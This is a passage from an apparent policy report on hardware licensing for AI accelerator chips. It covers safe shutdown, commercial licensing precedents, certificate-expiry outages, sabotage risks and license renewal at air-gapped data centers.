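A halt does less damage when the operator has time to prepare. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip asks for more licenses only after the last one has run out. A safe stop would begin earlier, for example:

1. A day before the lapse, and again an hour before, the chip reports how much of its allowance is left. At 2 GHz, an hour is 7.2 × 10^12 clock cycles.
2. In the last hour, the operator's software sends new work elsewhere and lets the chip finish short jobs, such as the scan it is reading.
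3. With 20 minutes left, a training run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training. If 10,000 chips each save 80 GB, the total is 800 terabytes, which takes just over 13 minutes at one terabyte per second.
4. At the lapse, the chip stops computing but keeps its memory powered, so that the operator can still copy data out.

The preparation should take place at the end of the licensed allowance, so that it doesn't extend the residual operating time. Most of it needs no protection against a dishonest owner, because an owner who ignores the warnings or skips the checkpoint would lose only their own work. Copying data out of a halted chip needs more care, because the circuits that remain on must not be usable for other computation.

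Petrie's 2025 hardware design makes a clean stop harder, because each security block counts down its own allowance. Blocks on busy paths would run out first, and the chip could start producing faulty results while most blocks still had allowance left. To prevent this, the operator's software would have to stop the work before the lowest allowance reached zero.

### Should a lapsed chip keep some capacity?

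The case for degraded modes assumes that some lapses will be mistakes, which is hard to dispute, and that a lawful user can do something worthwhile with a restricted chip. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the user and the restriction. The hospital loses nothing under a limit on links between servers and might cope with 30-second answers, but a training run that needs another 900 days has effectively stopped. Degraded modes therefore mainly protect small users and those who run existing models.

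Critics can reply that a smuggler's chip keeps as much capacity as the hospital's when its license lapses. This is true of every restriction that depends only on the license, and a smuggler can combine many chips. The remaining capacity also lasts indefinitely unless the designers set an end date.

Another objection is that degraded modes give attackers more ways to defeat the restriction. A halted chip's computing circuits are off, but a slowed chip's are still running, so an attacker only has to raise the limit on them. A cap on linked chips also needs a secure way to count them. This objection is sound, though a halt can be attacked too. Petrie warns that attackers may be able to disable the halting mechanism, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for more research on how attackers could get around throttling of any kind on current chips.

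A time limit on the degraded mode would address part of the objection to it. If a chip runs at 10% speed for 30 days after a lapse and then halts, it does three days' worth of full-speed work. A three-day grace period at full speed would give a smuggler the same amount of computing, but 30 days at reduced speed would give the hospital ten times as long to fix its renewal. However, the last chip would stop 27 days later than it would with the grace period, which matters in an emergency pause.

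A safe stop followed by a complete halt seems better for chips sent to places with a high risk of smuggling, because it protects an honest user's data and leaves a smuggler no computing capacity. A time-limited slow mode makes more sense at trusted sites, where most lapses would probably be mistakes.

### Recovering after a late renewal

A halted chip can recover only if the part that checks licenses keeps running. Once that part accepts the late license, a training run can resume from its last checkpoint. If the operator saved one just before the halt, the run loses only the time it spent waiting. If the halt came without warning and the run saves a checkpoint every hour, it also loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours across 10,000 chips.

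If a few chips' renewals don't arrive, the operator can replace those chips with licensed spares. This is harder if chips are allowed to communicate at full speed only within a fixed group, because someone would have to authorize each spare to join it. Data centers already face the same problem when a chip breaks.

With challenge-response, a late license works only while the chip still holds the nonce it sent. Suppose an isolated data center sends a courier to fetch licenses and switches off its halted chips to save electricity. When the chips restart, they generate new nonces and reject the licenses the courier brought. The operator therefore has to leave halted chips on until the courier returns.

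## Hardware that already depends on licenses

Several companies already sell equipment that checks for a license or code before doing some or all of its work. Nvidia licenses the software that shares a GPU between users, IBM rents out spare processors inside its mainframes, and Cisco licenses features of its network equipment. Intel tried to sell processor features this way and seems to have given up. Japanese machine tool makers go furthest, with machines that lock completely when someone moves them. They introduced the lock to keep the machines away from buyers barred by export controls.

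### Nvidia's virtual GPUs

Nvidia's virtual GPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same server. Each virtual machine requests a license from a license server when it starts, keeps the license while it runs and returns it when it shuts down.

NVIDIA says that in the version for AI computing, a virtual machine that fails to get a license works at full capability for 20 minutes before its performance drops to an idle level. A virtual machine that had a license but lost contact with the server keeps full capability for seven days by default. In both cases, full capability returns as soon as the machine gets a valid license. Distinguishing between the two cases would be less useful for AI chips, because a stolen chip has usually held a valid license too.

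Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16 describes a more gradual penalty for the graphics products. After 20 minutes without a license, the software limits the display to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working.

These limits count from the moment the virtual machine starts, so a restart presumably begins a new 20 minutes. If restarting took two minutes, an unlicensed user could work at full speed for 20 minutes out of every 22, or 91% of the time. This would be a serious loophole on a smuggled AI chip. The loophole matters less to Nvidia, whose customers want reliable service and have signed a contract.

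Nvidia's guide to its license system describes two options for sites without internet access. The customer can run a license server in its own data center, with no connection to Nvidia. An administrator downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's website and uploads it to the server. Alternatively, an isolated machine can have its own license file, matched to the identifier of its network hardware.

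Since release 3.4 of Nvidia's license system, the license file for a local server has been valid for three years after download. The server still issues short leases, but Nvidia can't use them to revoke access quickly, because the customer runs the server that renews them. If Nvidia refused to issue a new file, the old one could keep supplying licenses for up to three years, unless the purchased licenses in it expired sooner.

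Nvidia has had to deal with some of the same tricks that threaten chip licensing. A virtual machine can't get a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. NVIDIA (2026) says this rule is meant to stop users from turning back the clock, but the rule often blocks honest customers whose computers didn't adjust for daylight saving time. If an administrator restores an old copy of a local license server, the server stops producing the configuration files that new virtual machines need until the administrator fetches a reset file from Nvidia. This restriction probably guards against the same kind of attack as restoring an old copy of a chip's memory.

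The rules for isolated machines are looser. If one fails, the customer can release its license and use it on another machine, any number of times. But releasing a license doesn't disable an isolated machine, so a dishonest customer could apparently release the license of a working machine and run two machines on it until the license file expired.

When a connected machine crashes, it doesn't return its license, which stays unavailable to other machines for seven days. NVIDIA (2025) warns that a test lab that constantly creates and destroys virtual machines can run out of licenses this way, and recommends shorter leases.

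Nvidia also relies on contracts. Its software doesn't check for a license in some uses, such as running ordinary office programs on a whole GPU, and its status command then reports the product as licensed even if the machine has never obtained a license. Nvidia's *Product Specific Terms for vGPU Products* (2024) requires customers to report their usage when Nvidia asks, at most once a month. The scheme is still in use, and Nvidia last updated its licensing guide on November 5, 2026.

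### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand was closer to a chip license because the processor itself checked the license. Intel sold some server processors with special-purpose circuits switched off. A customer who paid for one of these features received a signed file, which software on the server wrote into the processor's permanent memory. The processor verified the signature and turned the feature on after a restart. A one-time purchase needed no renewal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand as a licensing system already deployed commercially.

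Intel first announced its pay-to-unlock program for processor features in 2021, under the name Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot. Intel offered it on the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors but not on the Xeon 6 that followed, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. In November 2025 Intel archived the project's public code repository, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* takes as a sign that development has ended.

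The trade press blames customers' dislike of paying again to use circuits they already owned, not a technical failure. Intel had met the same hostility years earlier, when it sold an activation code that unlocked extra cache memory and another feature on one Pentium model. TechRadar observes that hardware buyers generally expect a chip's full capabilities when they buy it.

An operating license would go further than Intel's optional extra, because it would cover the whole chip. Customers who objected to Intel's offer could buy from a competitor, but they would have less choice if the law required licenses for every comparable chip.

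### IBM's temporary capacity

IBM ships mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use for critical work, with more processors than the customer has paid to use. The customer can temporarily turn on the others by ordering a record, a file that authorizes a certain amount of extra capacity.

The terms vary with the purpose. IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand* (2012) describes 24-hour rentals for periods of heavy demand, paid for in advance or afterward. It also describes a three-day allowance for planned events such as moving a data center. A newer product lets customers shift work between a main site and a backup site. According to IBM, they can activate capacity at the backup site up to 12 times a year, for at most 12 months.

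IBM also supports machines that can't connect to its service network. It tells their owners to download the record from its website and carry it to the machine on removable media. Before a record expires, the owner can order a "replenishment" to extend it, and can keep doing so for as long as they need the extra capacity. Connected machines can order replenishments automatically, but owners of isolated ones have to place each order themselves. On older machines, customers could activate backup capacity by typing in a password, according to an IBM guide.

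IBM's temporary mainframe capacity is the closest commercial match to courier-delivered operating licenses. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) still documents it for the z17, the current mainframe generation, and the company has sold similar capacity on its Power servers. But when a temporary-capacity record expires, the customer loses only the rented capacity. The processors the customer bought keep working, so a late renewal slows the mainframe but doesn't stop it.

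### Why Cisco loosened its licensing

Cisco, which makes switches and routers for large networks, started with a stricter system. Customers had to register a device before they could use it fully, and the device then had to contact Cisco's cloud every 30 days. Customers who would not connect their equipment to the internet, such as governments, could get offline licenses.

Cisco replaced this system in late 2020, starting with versions 17.3.2 and 17.4.1 of its network software. It told customers they no longer needed to register each product or keep up the monthly contact. Most licenses are now "unenforced", according to Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy*, so the customer can turn on a feature right away and account for it later. On the Catalyst 9000, a major line of switches, nothing happens if the usage reports never arrive, according to Cisco's *Introduction to Smart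 Licensing*.

Cisco gave several reasons for the change. Registration delayed the first day of use. The required internet connection conflicted with some customers' security policies. Network staff also could not bring new equipment into service until the purchasing records were completely accurate, which cost money. Cisco says the new system's main aim is licensing "that does not interrupt the operations of your network".

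Each of these complaints would apply to operating licenses on AI chips, and an operator of thousands of accelerators would probably feel them more strongly. Cisco could loosen its checks because the worst result was some unpaid bills, which it could pursue later. An authority that did the same would lose control over smuggled chips.

Cisco still requires authorization for export-controlled licenses, and a few others, before the customer can use the feature. So it dropped technical enforcement where mostly its own revenue was at stake and kept it where export law was involved. Authorization before use is a weaker condition than regular renewal, though, and it applies to a feature, not the whole device.

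### Machine tools that lock when moved

A computer-controlled machine tool cuts metal to precise shapes, which makes it useful for making car parts, missiles, and nuclear equipment. Its maker can investigate the first buyer but has little control over resale.

In 2007 the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak began fitting relocation detectors to all its new machine tools. If an owner moves a machine, it won't run until Mazak supplies a unique code. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* recounts, as background, a court case over export violations that ended that June. Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring devices, was fined about $350,000 and lost the right to export certain products for three years. Four of its former executives received prison sentences.

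Brian Papke, president of Mazak's American subsidiary, acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). The practice spread anyway. A notice in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that the machine will stop working if someone moves it or if it vibrates too strongly. Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines* offers owners a password for the detector once they register the new owner and location.

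DMG MORI, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, describes the strictest procedure. Every machine has a GPS-based detector, and unlocking one takes three steps, according to DMG MORI's *Export Control*:

1. Export control staff register the coordinates of the site where the machine will stand and the name of the employee who will go there.
2. The employee visits the site, takes a new GPS reading and confirms that it matches.
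3. If it does, the machine can start. After an unauthorized move, it stays off.

The company says this also covers machines that change owners after a bankruptcy, when the original buyer may no longer be available to answer questions.

Like an operating license, the lock stops a diverted machine because the maker withholds something the machine needs, but it is triggered by movement instead of a date. A lawful owner who never moves the machine has nothing to renew, and an outage at the manufacturer affects only owners who are moving their machines. The weakness is that a smuggler who moves the machine without setting off the detector can run it indefinitely, since it has no expiry date.

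The procedure would also be hard to copy for accelerators. A machine tool weighs several tons and may stay in the same place for years, so a visit to each site is affordable. But data center staff can carry an accelerator by hand and may have good reasons to move it from one server to another.

CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* reports that some American export licenses allowed machine tools to work only under certain circumstances. Other licenses required the user to print a record of what the machine was doing and send it to the Commerce Department. Some companies can also see whether their products are operating in Iran and shut them down.

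CSIS examined a proposal to combine tracking, identity checks and a remote off switch in a separate security chip. It concluded that the technology would suit machine tools but not finished semiconductors, because nobody could embed it in a microprocessor. Petrie's later designs avoid this problem by building the check into the accelerator itself.

### The products compared

| Product | What the permission unlocks | Term | Without a connection | When permission ends | Status in late 2026 |
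|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia virtual GPUs | Full speed in a virtual machine | Leases of up to seven days by default; three years for a local server's file | Local license server or a file on the machine | Performance falls to an idle level, or in stages | In use |
| Intel On Demand | Extra circuits in a server processor | No expiry after a one-time purchase | Keeps working once activated | Does not arise | Apparently discontinued |
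| IBM temporary capacity | Extra mainframe processors | From 24 hours to 12 months, depending on the product | Owner carries in a file on removable media | Extra capacity goes, the rest stays | In use |
| Cisco network equipment | Individual features | Varies | Most features need no authorization | Usually a matter for the contract | In use, much looser since 2020 |
| Machine tool relocation lock | The whole machine | Until the machine moves | Lock works by itself; maker supplies a code or sends staff | Machine stops | In use |

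### How far the precedents carry over to AI chips

The basic arrangements for licensing AI chips already exist in commercial products. Intel has shipped processors that check signed files, IBM's customers carry license renewals to isolated machines, and Nvidia restricts unlicensed users in stages. These products are good evidence that ordinary companies can manage hardware licensing day to day.

These examples are poor evidence that a license check can withstand attack, because most of the customers have little reason to attack one. A bank that bypassed IBM's check would save some rent on processors, but it would risk a lawsuit and the loss of IBM's support for a machine that its business depends on.

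*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* borrows a classification of adversaries from CNAS. Minimal adversaries spend little on attacks and are very anxious not to get caught. Covert adversaries will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. Open adversaries will spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. The bank is a minimal adversary, a company that secretly runs smuggled accelerators is a covert one, and a state that has seized a data center may be an open one. Nvidia's driver lock can be fairly weak because it only has to deter minimal adversaries.

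The seller can also enforce its contract in court. Nvidia can demand a usage report, and Cisco can send a bill, because each has a contract with a customer it can identify and sue. A smuggler has no contract with the manufacturer and may live beyond the reach of the courts in the manufacturer's country, so the manufacturer has to rely on the technical lock alone.

Mistakes also do less harm in most of these schemes. An Intel customer whose activation failed still had a working processor, and an IBM customer whose record expires still has the permanent capacity. An authority whose mistakes could halt whole accelerators would need to be more reliable than most of these vendors need to be.

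Relocation locks are the most relevant precedent because they can disable the whole machine and are meant to stop, among others, buyers who intend to break the law. They have been on sale for almost 20 years, which shows that customers will accept such a lock on expensive equipment. How well they resist a determined buyer is much less certain, because manufacturers have little reason to publicize successful attacks. Even if no relocation lock had ever been defeated, a similar lock on accelerators might still fail, because an attacker may have thousands of identical chips to practice on.

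Whether customers accept a license seems to depend on what they get in return. IBM's customers get extra processors for a day, and Nvidia's get to divide an expensive GPU among many users. Intel's customers felt they were being charged for something they already owned. An operating license offers the buyer nothing by itself, but it could come with permission to import chips that would otherwise be unavailable. Industry experts told CSIS that manufacturers would build in monitoring technology if the gains from exporting outweighed the cost. Other interviewees thought buyers might accept the technology only if they had no choice, which would require that no foreign competitor sold an equivalent product without it.

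## How licensing could shut down lawful users

Buyers have another reason to resist operating licenses, which is that a mistake somewhere else could halt their chips. The objection runs as follows:

1. A system that fails closed will sooner or later shut out someone who has every right to use it.
2. People will come to rely on AI chips for services they can't safely do without.
3. Licensed chips all depend on the same few things, such as a signing key and a renewal server, so one failure can stop a great many of them.

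Licensing would add a new cause of large, simultaneous outages. Nobody has yet run a licensing scheme on AI chips, so the best evidence comes from other products that stopped working when a date passed.

### Products that stopped on an expiry date

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections, and the software failed. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the British regulator Ofcom, says the outage lasted almost 23 hours and hit all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as those of other brands on its network. Finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages so that returning traffic wouldn't overload the network.

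At 1:39 p.m. in Tokyo, nine minutes after the certificate expired, SoftBank found the same software failing in all its Ericsson packet switches. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) says that operators in 11 countries had the same failure at the same time. SoftBank installed an older version of the software and had restored service by 6:04 p.m. During the outage, people couldn't call for a fire engine or an ambulance, according to The Japan Times (2018). In Britain, the failure affected London's transport timetables and some hospital trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018).

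Firefox accepts an add-on, a small program that adds features to the browser, only if Mozilla has signed it. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one shared certificate, which expired on May 4, 2019. About 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons (Mooney, *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, 2019). *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (Mozilla, 2019) says that Mozilla sent out a new certificate in less than nine hours and that most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Mozilla released the last fix on May 24.

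VMware's ESX software runs many virtual machines on one server. In 2008 the company accidentally left a timer in an update, and the timer ran out on August 12. Customers who had installed the update could no longer start virtual machines or move them between servers, according to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008). VMware had a temporary patch by the next day and a corrected update on August 14. It is unclear how many customers had trouble, according to Ferguson's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* (2008).

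SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service went down worldwide for several hours in April 2023. Elon Musk blamed an expired certificate at a ground station, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which play video on a television, failed in March 2025. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) traces the fault to a ten-year certificate that expired on March 9, which left Google's servers unable to confirm that the devices were genuine. Google (2025) did not say how many devices were affected. It announced on March 17 that it had fixed the problem, but some owners had to wait until March 20.

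The Microsoft 365 outage of August 31 is the most likely case in 2026 of an expired certificate cutting off users. It hit email, Teams and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. According to an error message that a reader sent to Born's Tech and Windows World (*EX1464935*, 2026), an internal Microsoft certificate had expired. Microsoft blamed a problem with a "core authentication configuration", according to Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026). Microsoft's explanation is consistent with an expired certificate but doesn't confirm one.

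An issuer's mistake can also cancel permissions that haven't expired. In July 2026 the certificate authority Harica found that a month's worth of its certificates broke its own policy. It began revoking them five days after issuing the last one, according to RWTH Aachen (2026), a German university that uses Harica's certificates. Antipov (2026) reports in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* that in October an error in GoDaddy's documentation led to the revocation of 403,643 certificates, and that browsers began to distrust government websites.

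These incidents support the first premise, and they don't seem to be rare. DigiCert (2026) found that more than a third of the organizations it surveyed had an outage from an expired certificate in the past year, though DigiCert sells certificates and benefits from concern about such outages.

### What went wrong, and why repairs were slow

A small mistake caused a mass outage because the expiry date was shared. O2 and SoftBank failed within minutes of each other because they had bought the same software. Some Firefox users were spared because each browser rechecked its add-ons about once a day, at its own time. This gave Mozilla time to send out an instruction to skip the check before their browsers had run it.

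Forgetfulness only partly explains these outages. Mozilla knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate (Saint-Andre and Miller, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, 2019). But the team in charge believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates, and nobody had tested the browser with its clock set forward (Mozilla, *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result*, 2019). O2 couldn't have forgotten its certificate, because Ericsson had never told it of the risk. Limoncelli (*Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, 2018) argues that such outages have many contributing factors, one of which is that companies renew certificates too rarely to get good at it.

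Several repairs depended on the system that had failed. Mozilla's fix was an add-on that needed a signature, but the company had switched off its signing system at the start of the emergency. The key for making a new certificate was stored offline in a secure location, so an engineer had to drive there. The first few certificates weren't quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two. A Chromecast had to be connected to receive its fix, but owners who had tried a factory reset couldn't set the device up again.

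Windows Update could run into a similar problem. Microsoft warns in *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) that the certificates PCs use to recognize its update servers expire in May and June 2027. PCs that don't receive the replacements could lose later security fixes (Pogorelec, *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, 2026).

Licensing would also rule out some of the workarounds available in these cases. VMware's customers could set their clocks back to before August 12, although VMware warned that this might break databases and mail servers. SoftBank went back to older software. Mozilla considered changing the date Firefox used for its check. A smuggler would try all three on a licensed chip, so the chip has to block clock changes and firmware below its minimum version, even when an honest owner needs them.

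These incidents are a good guide to failures in the parts of a licensing scheme that change rarely, such as the signing key, the firmware and the renewal server's own certificate, but a poorer guide to failures in the licenses themselves, which software would renew every few days or weeks. A license also leaves time for repairs. With a 30-day term, a renewal every 20 days and a week's grace, chips can run for 17 days after a missed renewal. Google needed 11 days to fix the last Chromecasts, so an outage of that length at the license authority wouldn't have stopped any chips.

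That margin doesn't help if the fault is inside the chip. A timer like VMware's, left in licensing firmware by mistake, would halt a chip even if its license had three weeks left. The third premise is therefore strongest for firmware and circuits that every chip shares.

### Shutting chips down on purpose

An attacker could halt other people's chips by flooding the license authority's renewal servers with traffic or wrecking them. The attack would work if the servers stayed down for longer than the chips can run without a renewal, so shorter license terms make lawful users easier to shut down. In the earlier examples, the chips can run without a renewal for six days at a site with a high risk of diversion and 54 days at a trusted data center.

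A network cut affects everyone behind it in the same way. Petrie suggests satellite links as one backup, but the Starlink outage shows that a satellite network can also have expiry dates that people forget. An authority that relied on satellite links would need to check that they couldn't fail for the same reason as the ordinary renewal system.

It would be worse if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys because, as Petrie notes, the chips would be permanently disabled. If licensing were in firmware, an update containing a new public key could restart the halted chips, but this wouldn't work in the 2025 design because its keys are hard-wired.

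Multi-party signing protects against theft but can make this kind of attack easier. If every license needs signatures from *m* of *n* regulators, each with one key, destroying *n* − *m* + 1 keys blocks all renewals. In the earlier example of six regulators out of nine, a saboteur has to destroy only four keys, two fewer than a thief has to steal. If all nine had to sign, one lost key would stop every renewal. Any four of the nine regulators could also halt the chips for political reasons by refusing to sign.

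A flaw in the security logic could let an attacker stop chips directly. Petrie's stated goals include preventing anyone from exploiting the security blocks to block legitimate use. To catch sabotage during design or manufacturing, Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits. Rohlf (2024) argues that a software flaw in this kind of mechanism would affect every chip that has it and would be harder to fix than a flaw in ordinary software. Rohlf's concern is that smugglers could bypass the check, but a flaw that let attackers halt chips would affect just as many of them.

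Some defenses against smugglers could also disable lawful users' chips. If an ordinary power disturbance set off Petrie's glitch detectors across a data center, they would erase the chips' allowances, and every chip there would need new licenses at once. Adding more blocks to a chip also raises the chance that at least one will break. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a given year, about 1% of chips would have at least one broken block by the end of the year, or about 1,000 chips in a data center with 100,000. These breakdowns would be scattered, so they would look more like ordinary hardware failures than a mass outage.

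The authority might also refuse to renew a lawful user's license on bad evidence or for political reasons. Petrie's 2025 paper does not cover who decides, or how. Backup keys and spare servers would not help, because the system would be working as designed. The user would need legal protection, such as advance notice, a stated reason and a court that can order a renewal.

### Nvidia's argument and the replies

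Nvidia argued against building kill switches into chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It said that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch would permanently build such a weakness into the hardware, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

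The post's examples of systems that could be at risk include CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. Most licensing proposals cover only data center accelerators, and many of these devices presumably use other GPUs, so the examples are less relevant to licensing than they look. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But the same paper warns that attacks could cause serious harm once AI runs essential services. The second premise is therefore weak for scanners and radar today, but it would be much stronger if hospitals and utilities came to depend on models in large data centers.

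Nvidia objected to a switch that someone could use remotely, without the owner's knowledge or consent. An operating license can be public, with its terms written into the sales contract, and hackers who broke into the licensing authority's servers would have no off command to send. They could block renewals, but chips would keep running until their licenses lapsed. The comparison to the Clipper chip is also loose, because a key that signs licenses doesn't give its holder access to anyone's data.

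Petrie's 2025 paper comes closest to answering the objection that licensing creates single points of failure. It proposes backups for each of three failures: the loss of keys, the theft of keys and the loss of the network. This applies the layered protection that Nvidia recommends to licensing. It answers the objection fairly well for servers and keys, which an authority can duplicate, but less convincingly for the license check itself, which the authority can't replace once the chips are in use. Using several kinds of security block on each chip doesn't help a lawful user either, because a serious fault in any one kind could spoil the chip's work.

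Nvidia's virtual GPU software slows to an idle level when it can't renew a license. The company evidently accepts restricting a product after a failed renewal if the customer has agreed to it and the restriction is in software that Nvidia can fix. Customers would have no choice if the law required a license for the whole chip, and Nvidia couldn't fix a faulty check with a software update if the check were built into the circuits.

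### What each remedy costs

Some precautions cost the authority no control at all. It can test chips with their clocks set forward, keep a list of everything in the system that expires, and rehearse repairs before it needs them. After the O2 outage, Ofcom said it would expect operators to get specific assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates. Buyers of licensed chips could demand the same. Most of the other remedies help honest users by giving up some control over dishonest ones:

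| Failure | Remedy | What the authority gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Many licenses lapse together | Spread out the renewal dates | Refusals take longer to reach every chip |
| The renewal service goes down | Let any one of several issuers renew | One careless or corrupt issuer is enough for a smuggler |
| An attacker destroys the signing keys | Keep encrypted backups in several places | Thieves have more copies to aim for |
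| An outage outlasts the licenses | Hold emergency licenses in escrow | Whoever gets one gains extra running time |
| Faulty renewals halt chips everywhere | Issue an override that every chip accepts | Smuggled chips start again too |
| The authority refuses unfairly | Keep renewing until an appeal is over | Smugglers can appeal to gain time |
| A vital service would stop | Let chips for named uses fail open | Those chips can run forever if stolen |

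Spreading out renewal dates is probably the best trade-off. In the scheme with 17 days of tolerance, if an outage begins just before every chip is due to renew, all of them halt on day 17. If the renewal dates are spread evenly over the 20-day cycle, only a twentieth of the chips halt each day from day 17, and the last one runs until day 37. Engineers would have time to save the most important services. However, the authority would need up to 37 days to stop every chip, whereas with a common renewal date it could refuse everyone just before that date and finish in 17.

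Emergency licenses need more care. The authority would sign a spare license for each chip and leave it with a third party, such as a court, which would release it only if renewals had failed for, say, ten days. The numbering in the stored-license design makes this fairly safe. While a chip runs on license 13, the third party holds an emergency license numbered 14. When the chip accepts its ordinary license 14, the emergency one becomes useless, and the authority deposits a new one numbered 15. A thief who stole both the chip and its emergency license would gain one extra term. Challenge-response rules out signing licenses in advance, so the third party would need a working signing key, which is far more dangerous to entrust to someone else.

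After the Firefox outage, Mooney recommended looking into a "big red button" that could send a fix to every user. VMware's customers had wanted something similar in 2008, but the company said its code had no licensing back door. A licensing authority could sign one override that lets every chip run for another 30 days. But the override would also make smuggled chips work again, and it would fail if the fault was in the code that reads it. If chips accept overrides at all, they should accept each one only once and add a fixed amount of time.

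Failing open keeps a service running but sacrifices later control, as Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates illustrate. The first of them expired on June 24, 2026. According to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026), PCs that missed the replacement would keep starting normally but would not receive Microsoft's future blocks on unsafe startup software.

An accelerator can't reliably tell a hospital's work from anyone else's, so the authority would have to exempt particular chips instead of particular uses. Exempt chips would be the ones most worth stealing. Exempting 1% of a million chips would exempt 10,000, the scale of unauthorized use that Petrie's hardware design is meant to prevent. A hospital would be better off with long license terms and an ordinary backup server whose chips don't need licenses. The server might run the hospital's scan-reading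 model slowly, but it would keep working through a licensing outage, and the authority wouldn't have to exempt any accelerators.

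## Licensing chips in disconnected data centers

Some data centers normally operate disconnected from the license authority, because their operators deliberately removed the outside connection or never had a reliable one. Every license renewal at these sites has to work without that connection.

### Why some sites have no connection

Classified work is the best-known reason to disconnect a data center. A network with no outside link is much harder to break into, and a spy inside it can't easily send files out. Amazon opened its first air-gapped cloud for classified American work in 2014. It now plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, so 1.3 gigawatts could power about 1.3 million. Not all of this capacity will be air-gapped,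 because the plan includes Amazon's cloud for unclassified government work. Isolated sites can train models as well as run them. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies train models on their own data inside an isolated system.

AI companies may also disconnect data centers to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers. It puts model development on an air-gapped network. Computers that handle the weights sit in enclaves within that network, and a physical limit on outgoing data keeps anyone from sending the weights out quickly.

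Other sites, such as ships and polar research stations, are simply remote. The FedScoop commentary *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that American government computing has long assumed a reliable connection.

How a site can renew its licenses depends on how disconnected it is:

- With an intermittent connection, the link works some of the time. Software can renew licenses whenever the link is up, so the licenses only have to outlast the longest gap.
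- With a one-way connection, hardware lets data in but not out, or out but not in. An inbound link can deliver stored licenses automatically. It can't support challenge-response, because the chips' nonces have no way out.
- With a full air gap, people have to carry everything in and out.

### A renewal by courier

Some software companies already renew licenses at sites without internet access. HP's *Managing Offline Licenses* explains how to do this for its remote-desktop software. A local license server creates a request file, and an administrator carries it on a USB stick to a connected computer and uploads it. The administrator then downloads a response file and carries it back. The response file works only on the server that made the request, and only for seven days.

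An air-gapped data center with 100,000 chips could use a similar procedure for challenge-response licenses:

1. A local server collects the chips' nonces in one file.
2. Security staff check the file and copy it to a new storage device, with two people approving the transfer.
3. A courier takes the device to a connected computer or directly to the authority.
4. The authority decides whether to renew, signs the licenses and gives them to the courier.
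5. Staff at the data center load the licenses onto a separate computer and check them before they reach the internal network.
6. The local server delivers each license to the chip that requested it.

Step 5 matters because the returning storage device could carry malicious software. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. Licenses should be easy to screen, since staff can check each signature with the authority's public key and discard anything in the file that isn't a license.

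The courier's journey also slows revocation. If the authority signs the licenses on Monday, receives a theft report on Tuesday, and can't reach the courier before the licenses arrive on Wednesday, the chips start a full new term. A dishonest operator could also keep the licenses for weeks before loading them. To prevent this, a chip could discard any nonce more than seven days old, much as HP's response files expire. The chip would need only a timer that runs while it is on.

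### What has to leave the site

With stored licenses, the operator sends the chips' device IDs out of the data center once, which Petrie suggests could be done by email or through a web portal. After that, licensing only requires sending data into the data center. If each license is 200 bytes, a set for 100,000 chips is 20 megabytes.

An authority that receives nothing from a disconnected data center can't tell whether the chips there have used their earlier licenses, so the site could stockpile unused ones. Signed usage reports would reveal a stockpile, but sending them across the air gap would give up the main advantage of stored licenses.

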